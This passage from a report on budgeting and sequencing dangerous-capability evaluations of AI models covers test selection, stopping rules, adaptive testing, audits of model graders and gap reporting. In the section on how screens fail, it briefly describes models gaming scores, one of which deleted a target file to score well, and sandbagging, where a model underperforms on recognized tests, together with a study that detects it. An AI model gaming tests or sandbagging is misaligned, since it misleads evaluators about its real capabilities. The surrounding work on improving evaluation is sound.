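An evaluator can start with the risk-weighted set and add rules that protect against its mistakes. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. The closest equivalent to a fixed guarantee here is to require one test whatever its estimated harm. Requiring test 5 changes nothing, because it is already in the best set. Requiring test 3 makes the set worse by 5 units, and requiring test 6 makes it worse by 34.

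Theory also gives some support for mixing. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models evaluators who use tests of different severity to track how dangerous AI systems are becoming. In one scenario, danger rises from 0 to 10 and the evaluators want to know when it passes 5. With weak but even testing, the chance that they never notice is just under 10%. If most of the testing stops at level 6, that chance rises to about 40%. If most of the effort goes above level 6, the evaluators badly underestimate the danger until it reaches that level.

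Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current estimated level of danger and tests for more severe dangers. The numbers in their model are illustrative, and the model puts all dangers on one scale, which doesn't fit attackers who differ in six attributes. The model is a reason to avoid putting the whole budget into one kind of test, but an evaluator can't use it to decide how to divide 200 hours.

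The table shows what three mixed rules would cost in the example, separately and in one combination.

| Rule added to the risk-weighted strategy | Tests run | Harm addressed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 54 | – |
| At least one test for each of three broad actor classes | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 54 | 0 |
| A reserve of 20 hours for unexpected pathways | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 49 | 5 |
| One test drawn at random from all six, then the best set that includes it | Depends on the draw | 47.5 on average | 6.5 on average |
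| The actor minimum and the reserve together | 2, 4, 5 | 42 | 12 |

#### A minimum for each actor class

The three classes are novices (tests 1 and 2), lone researchers and criminal groups (tests 3 and 4), and expert teams and states (tests 5 and 6). The best set already includes a test from each class, so requiring at least one per class doesn't change it. The requirement still protects against later changes. For example, if someone lowered the estimate for test 5, the evaluator could otherwise drop every test for expert teams and states.

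The hours needed depend on how the evaluator groups attackers into classes. If lone researchers and criminal groups are separate classes, the shortest plan that covers every class is tests 2, 3, 4 and 5, which takes 220 hours. If states are their own class and expert teams are in the middle class, the shortest plan is tests 2, 4 and 6, which also takes at least 220 hours. In either case, the evaluator has to find 20 more hours, merge classes or accept a smaller test for one of them. Writing down the classes before estimating the hours makes it harder to leave out an attacker because testing for it would take too long.

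The same three-class minimum improves worst-actor-first considerably. It rules out test 6, because 200 hours can't also cover the other two classes, so the evaluator starts with test 5. If the criminal group is next on the list, followed by the researcher and the novices, the plan is tests 5, 4, 1 and 2, which cover 54. If the researcher ranks above the group, the plan is tests 5, 3 and 2, which cover 39. Zhang's attributes don't determine whether the group or the researcher is "worse", because each is stronger in different ways.

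#### A reserve for unexpected pathways

A reserve is for open-ended testing and following up on surprises. METR (2025) includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviors in its safety framework. Such work can't be placed on a ranked list because nobody can estimate the harm from a pathway that nobody has thought of.

In this example, holding back 60 hours loses no more than holding back 20. Either reserve rules out the best set of tests, and the next best set scores 5 units less but takes only 140 hours, which leaves 60. The evaluator keeps 30% of the budget in reserve and gives up about 9% of the harm addressed. To make up the loss, each reserved hour would have to address only about 0.08 units, slightly less than an hour of the least productive test on the list. The reserve would also cover tests that take longer than planned. For an evaluator who doubts the estimates, this is probably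 a better plan than the one that scores 54.

#### Some tests chosen at random

An evaluator who keeps using the same estimates and picks no tests at random never runs tests 3 and 6, and so never finds out whether the estimates for those tests were too low. Anyone who knows the scoring rule can also predict which tests will be skipped. Choosing one test at random gives every attacker on the list some chance of being covered.

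The loss averages 6.5 units but varies widely with the test drawn. Drawing test 1, 2, 4 or 5 loses nothing, because the best set already includes it. Drawing test 3 loses 5 units, and drawing test 6 loses 34. Leaving test 6 out of the draw reduces the average loss to 1 unit, but the state program then again has no chance of being covered.

Random draws are also slow to reveal mistakes. If one of six tests is drawn at random for each new model, there is a 40% chance that test 3 still hasn't been drawn after five models. Choosing every test at random would be worse, because in the airline experiment random choice found less than a third as much as the best method when the budget was small. A random draw therefore works best as a small part of the plan, with each test's chance of selection recorded beforehand.

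#### Combining the rules

The actor minimum alone doesn't reduce coverage, and the 20-hour reserve alone reduces it by 5 units, but together they reduce it by 12. Adding the reserve removes test 5 from the plan, and adding the minimum puts it back, which leaves room only for tests 4 and 2. The resulting plan uses 160 hours and leaves 40 in reserve, but no remaining test fits into the 20 hours beyond the required reserve. With 220 expert hours, the evaluator could follow both rules and still cover 54 units.

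## Ordering the tests, saving expert time and reporting the gaps

After choosing a set of tests, an evaluator has to decide when to run each one. Automated tests take hours and can show that some expert work is unnecessary, while an uplift trial can take longer than the whole evaluation period. A sensible order is therefore to start the slowest work first and, while that is under way, run the other tests from least to most resource-intensive.

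### A sequence for one window

Stelling and colleagues quote a developer's two-stage testing policy. The developer first runs public benchmarks, such as LAB-Bench for biology and Cybench for hacking. It then runs in-depth tests that compare the model with experts on questions about biological weapons and check whether the model can break into secured targets in a safe environment. The table extends this idea to a 20-day window.

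| When | Work | Rule for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Before access | Fix profiles and thresholds, vet experts, rehearse on the preceding model, start any uplift trial | Drop a test if nobody can name a result that would change the decision |
| Days 1–3 | Run automated screens and read the transcripts of failures | Call in experts if a score is above the cutoff or hard to interpret |
| Days 4–13 | Run expert-graded tests where the screens left the decision open | Stop when no remaining result could change the decision |
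| Days 14–17 | Follow up surprises and repeat unclear tests | Stop on day 17, whatever is left |
| Days 18–20 | Write up results and gaps | Count unfinished tests as untested |

An uplift trial has to use an early version of the new model or the model before it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether novices planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus got more help from a pre-launch version of Beam than from Kimi K3, an existing model. The trial had 20 participants and no laboratory work. Outside specialists helped design a weighted scoring rubric, and an expert applied it to each final plan. At half an hour per plan, that is about ten hours of grading. The developer acknowledges that one participant's plan could noticeably shift a group's average, so a trial this small can reveal a large difference between models but can't rule out a moderate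 one.

Screening models first saves expert time but misses some dangerous models that the expert-graded test would have caught. Suppose the expert-graded test catches 90% of dangerous models, the screen catches 80%, and experts test only the models that the screen flags. If the two tests' errors are independent, together they catch 72%. Lowering the screen's cutoff until it catches 98% raises that to 88%, but gives the experts more false alarms to check. The evaluator should choose the cutoff using the preceding model, before anyone has a reason to want a particular result.

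### When to stop

One success can be enough to stop a test if the task meets the threshold and a transcript shows that the model did the work. The evaluator can spend the remaining hours on the safeguards.

It takes many attempts to show that a model rarely succeeds. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 5%, the evaluator needs 59 failures in a row, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail that often with a probability of only about 4.8% (0.95⁵⁹). If the plan allows one success, it takes 93 attempts. The evaluator has to choose between these plans in advance, because planning for 59 attempts, seeing a success and then continuing until the figures look better reduces the confidence below 95%. The result also applies only to the task, tools and token budget tested, so 59 failures to exploit one flaw are weak evidence about a different flaw.

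### When an earlier model's result still counts

Bova and colleagues assume in their model of testing that results persist as AI systems improve, so only tests between the old and new levels of capability provide new information. This is a reasonable starting point for successes, because if the last model could do something dangerous and the new one is at least as strong, the evaluator can assume the danger remains. Failures by the last model are less likely to hold for the new one.

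| Earlier result | What has changed | Can the evaluator reuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| The old model gave dangerous help | The new model scores at least as well on related screens | Yes; test the safeguards instead |
| The old model failed by a wide margin | Nothing relevant, and related screens show no gain | Yes, until a date set in advance |
| The old model failed | Better scores, better tools or cheaper computing | No |
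| The old model nearly succeeded | Anything | No |

If an uplift trial was run on the previous model, the evaluator can check whether its result still holds by running the participants' tasks automatically on both models. If the new model does clearly better on a step where participants got stuck, a reassuring result no longer applies. If the scores are equal, the result probably still holds, though an automated test can miss improvements in how well a model explains things to a novice.

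### How screens fail

#### Scores at the top or bottom

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. This can happen quickly. According to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, models reached human-level scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, within a year of its release in 2023. LAB-Bench came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for experts with internet access. Once a model scores high on a benchmark, the evaluator can no longer use that benchmark to argue that the model is safe, although the score doesn't prove that it is dangerous.

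Very low scores can also hide differences between models. Meta gave four open models ten practice machines to break into, and none fully compromised any of them. But the models completed between 41% and 54% of the intermediate steps on average, with help after each failed step. A pass-or-fail score would have been zero for all four, and would have shown no progress until a model fully compromised a machine.

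#### A score without the skill

Gekker and colleagues describe a model that wrote a command to open a file, then wrote the file's correct contents without running the command. It had evidently seen the puzzle in training. In another case, an AI system had to produce output identical to a certain file, so it deleted the file, produced nothing and got a nearly perfect score. They also point out that one hacking competition often used to test models includes general programming puzzles, such as finding a way through a maze, which have little to do with cyberattacks.

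Biology has similar problems. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that a model can solve some genetic-sequence tasks using simple features such as sequence length. An evaluator can check for this by removing the shortcut and seeing whether the score drops sharply. The review also cautions that accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may not predict success in a laboratory, and the two studies of novices in biology suggest the same.

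#### The skill without a score

A model can also score below its true ability. Meta noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes described how to solve a hacking puzzle without carrying out the steps, which may partly explain why it solved none of the hardest ones.

A model might also hold back because it recognizes a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tried to detect this by looking for models that fail easy questions while passing hard ones. They told models to act with maximum caution, either on one category of harmful requests or only when a trigger phrase appeared. Their check caught at least 80% of these cases at a cutoff that also flagged 10% of ordinary models. A model that holds back evenly on every question produces a more normal pattern of answers, so an evaluator would need to compare its results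 with earlier ones to catch it. The experiment tested refusals by models that had been told to be cautious, which is probably easier to spot than a capable model's own attempt to hide a skill.

### Tests that repeat one another

Running five similar benchmarks can reveal little more than running one, even if it looks thorough. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran eight safety benchmarks on 192 models and found that three underlying factors explained 77% of the differences between models. Scores on two benchmarks about refusing harmful requests had a correlation of 0.89.

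Capability benchmarks overlap as well. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. From a model's scores on five of the benchmarks, they could predict its other scores with a median error of about four percentage points. When they repeated this for 27 models, using only data from before each model's release plus five of its own scores, the median error was still under five points.

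#### Why a prediction rarely replaces a dangerous-capability test

A small median error can hide a few large ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that their method is unreliable for a model whose abilities don't resemble those of any earlier model, which is the kind of model an evaluator should worry about. Their data also come mostly from mathematics, coding, tool use and general knowledge.

Even when scores on two tests are fairly strongly correlated, predicting one from the other can leave a wide margin of error. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), scores on a software-repair benchmark and on GPQA have a correlation of 0.72, but the 95% prediction interval for one given the other extends about 16 points in each direction. If an evaluator would become concerned at a score of 70% and the predicted score is 60%, the interval runs from about 44% to 76%. Because the actual score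 could fall on either side of 70%, the evaluator has to run the test.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports tests of methods that predict a full score from a few questions. When researchers fitted these methods to weaker models and tried them on the strongest 30%, all but one did worse than averaging a random sample of questions. A new frontier model is usually stronger than the models in the data, so a random sample is the safer shortcut.

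Predictions are still useful for ordering the tests. If a new benchmark has no scores, a language model can forecast results from the benchmark's description. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) finds such forecasts too rough for exact scores but useful for judging which tests will be harder. An evaluator could also write down a prediction before each screen and send any result that differs greatly from it to an expert.

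Some overlap between tests is worthwhile. Gekker and colleagues recommend it because a capable model may fail one test for an accidental reason, and a second test of the same skill can show that the model has it. The second test should differ in format or tools, since the model will probably fail a near-copy for the same reason.

#### Choosing each question from the last answer

Adaptive testing reduces the number of questions within a test. It usually relies on item response theory, which school examiners also use. In the version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use, the chance that a model with ability θ passes a question is

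P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. The information from one answer is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the model has an even chance of passing. With a = 2, a question at 50% gives 1 unit of information and a question at 98% gives about 0.08. One well-matched question is therefore worth about 13 that are too easy, which is also why a saturated benchmark reveals so little. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of θ and picks the most informative remaining question.

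Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed about ten questions to recover the full score on several benchmarks, cutting the cost by 97% to 99%. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) used 41 of a benchmark's 5,600 questions to closely match the ability estimates from the full set. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that the approach also works on highly varied safety benchmarks.

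None of these results comes from a test of dangerous capabilities. Calibrating the questions requires answers from many models, and few private tests have them. Ten questions may estimate a model's average ability well and still skip the one step that holds attackers back. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of these methods, adds that sequential rounds take more calendar time and that different models get different questions, which makes the models harder to compare. If experts need a day to grade each answer, asking ten questions one at a time takes half of a 20-day window. Choosing questions in two or three batches is a better compromise.

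### How sensitivity and timing affect detection

Bova and colleagues' model shows how much better tests help. Suppose a model's danger is *d* levels above the threshold, and tests detect danger at a constant rate *k* per level. Then

chance of missing the crossing = e^(−kd)

Bova and colleagues compare two detection rates, one four times the other. Rates of 0.5 and 2 reproduce their results:

| Levels above the threshold | Chance of missing it, rate 0.5 | Chance of missing it, rate 2 |
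|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 14% |
| 2 | 37% | 2% |
| 5 | 8% | Under 0.01% |

If danger rises by one level per time step, evaluators who notice the crossing do so 1.5 steps late on average at the lower rate and 0.5 steps late at the higher one. The weak tests usually detect the problem eventually, but detecting it in a model several levels later doesn't help an evaluator decide whether to release the current one.

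Preparing the next test early reduces both the wait and the effort needed later. A constant rate of 0.46 gives evaluators a 90% chance of noticing by the fifth level above the threshold. If they have no tests for the first three levels, they need a rate of 1.15 over the other two, which is 2.5 times as high, to have the same chance.

The model assumes that new tests are independent of old ones. With one test at a rate of 0.5, the chance of missing a danger one level above the threshold is 61%. Adding an independent test with the same rate lowers that chance to 37%, but adding a copy of the first test leaves it at 61%. The model also assumes that tests never give false alarms, and Bova and colleagues say that the detection rates of real tests are difficult to infer. An evaluator can use the model to compare plans, but should not quote its percentages as the reliability of an actual test.

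### Letting a model do most of the grading

When a test produces written answers, grading them can take more expert time than any other step. Grading 1,000 answers at ten minutes each takes 167 hours. If a language model grades them all and experts check a random 200, the experts need about 33 hours.

The check also estimates the grader's reliability. If experts find no grading errors in 100 randomly chosen answers, the error rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence, because a grader with a 3% error rate would get all 100 right only about 4.8% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). The upper limit is about 1.5% if they find no errors in 200 answers, and 4.7% if they find one error in 100.

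A grader with a low overall error rate can still mark many working answers as wrong, which is the worst mistake on a dangerous-capability test. Suppose only ten of the 100 audited answers work, and the grader gets all ten right. It could still miss up to 26% of working answers in general, because a grader with that miss rate would get all ten right about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

*BIABench* (2026), which tests AI agents on the analysis of biological images, has an example of this problem. Claude Sonnet 5 and an expert agreed on 87% of the 922 items that both graded. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On the 221 most critical items, agreement was 97%, but a grader that passed everything would have agreed with the expert 96% of the time, because the expert failed only eight of them. The model caught four of those eight.

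The model also abstained on 20% of the items. The expert could grade 63% of these, and about two in five of those graded were failures. An evaluator who ignored the model's abstentions, or counted them as passes, would have missed many problems. This evidence is limited to one expert on one kind of biology, and errors in image analysis may not resemble errors in virology or chemistry, so each new test needs its own audit.

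Several precautions make the audit more useful:

- Experts grade without seeing the model's marks.
- They check every answer that the model marks as borderline or declines to grade.
- They draw separate random samples from the passes and the failures, with more from whichever group would hide the costlier mistake.
- They repeat the audit when the grading model or the questions change.

Clearer grading criteria help too. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which grades long research reports, switching from three marks to yes or no raised agreement between model and human graders by about 20 percentage points. Running the same model grader twice can't replace an audit, because the grader can repeat its mistake. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends comparing the grader's marks with human grades, randomizing the order of answers and checking whether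 the grader favors longer ones.

### What to report about each attacker

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard, developed with 23 experts, for reporting on chemical and biological benchmarks. Developers should state what result would rule a capability in or out, which safeguards were on, and whether anyone compared an automated grader with human graders. They should also say what would prove their conclusions wrong, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed. If a detail is too hazardous to publish, an independent organization can check it and publish a statement.

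Even if a report meets this standard for each test, readers may not know which attackers the tests covered. An evaluator can show the coverage in a table like this one, which uses examples from the earlier test plans.

| Status | Profile | Reason | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | Novices troubleshooting in a laboratory | Ran a trial | The measured uplift for similar people and tasks, with its range |
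| Inferred from a success | Biologists with six months | Biologists with two weeks succeeded | They could probably succeed too |
| Inferred from a failure | A small expert team | A team at least as strong on all six attributes failed with the model | They would probably fail too |
| Untested | Lone graduate researcher | Not enough expert hours | None |
| Untested | State program | No comparable team available | None |
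| Excluded | An institution of 100 people with under $1,000 | Contradictory profile | No test needed |

Meta's report on its open-weight coding model is a partial example of how to report gaps. Meta explains why it left out attackers who retrain the model. It also lists subjects it didn't test, such as attacks on cloud systems, and notes that its hacking tests used only basic tools and no realistic corporate network. The model had ten attempts at each hacking puzzle, each lasting at most 15 minutes. Meta chose that limit because successful attempts usually finished much sooner, but in Zhang's terms the test still represents an attacker with less than a day.

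Meta drew broader conclusions, judging that releasing the model was unlikely to increase biological or chemical risk from either low-skilled or highly skilled actors. Both judgments are inferences because all of Meta's tests were automated. A table organized by attacker would have made that clear.

#### A public registry

Zhang proposes a public registry of the attacker tiers that evaluators have covered. Developers would describe attackers by all six attributes in their safety policies and explain in each model's documentation how the tests matched those descriptions. An independent body would check both, then record the profiles and results. Evaluators would submit the attacker profiles before knowing the results, as economists do with plans for randomized trials, so that nobody could change a profile afterward to fit a reassuring score.

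The registry should store whole profiles, because a chart of covered tiers can look complete while most pairs of tiers remain uncovered. Five well-chosen profiles include all 29 tiers but only 75 of the 350 pairs (21%). Attackers could use the registry to find where testing is weakest. Zhang would keep some dual-use details private, and the independent body could also delay publishing a serious gap until someone has tested it.

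### Revising priorities after release

Evaluators can use reports of actual misuse to correct the estimates behind a test plan. For each case, they can record the attacker's profile, the step where the model helped and whether an existing test would have predicted that help. If criminals repeatedly use a model to research targets but the plan covers only exploit writing, the next plan should include target research.

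Raw counts of misuse reports can mislead because some attackers are easier to catch. If a developer detects half of the novices who misuse its model but only 5% of the state programs, ten reports about novices and one about a state program would imply about 20 of each. The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor copies on other people's machines, so it can infer very little from a lack of reports.

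Minor incidents deserve attention if testing was limited. Bova and colleagues treat that combination as a sign that evaluators have underestimated the risk, and recommend testing for dangers beyond those already reported. An evaluator who tested only for last year's incidents would be late to find new dangers.

### Signs of a poor choice

The clearest warning sign in test selection is an identical list of tests for every model. Some tests must be repeated so that models can be compared, but abilities and attackers change. Gekker and colleagues advise estimating a test suite's useful life when designing it. If models have scored near a benchmark's maximum for two releases and it still takes up testing time, the evaluator should be able to explain why.

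Another sign is that the highest priorities are all easy to test. An evaluator may run the available automated benchmarks and afterward describe them as the most important. A dated list of priorities, written before anyone estimates the cost of each test, makes this easy to spot. If every test the evaluator dropped needed scarce experts or a secure laboratory, the budget probably set the priorities. That may be unavoidable, but the report should give the budget as the reason.

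The most misleading way to report a gap is to write "no evidence of uplift" for an attacker nobody tested. The phrase would be true even if the evaluator had run no tests at all. A report should use it only alongside the number of participants, the tasks and the largest uplift that the results can't rule out. For the lone graduate researcher in the table, the report should say that the test needed 60 expert hours, that the evaluator used them elsewhere, and that the model's uplift for this attacker is unknown.
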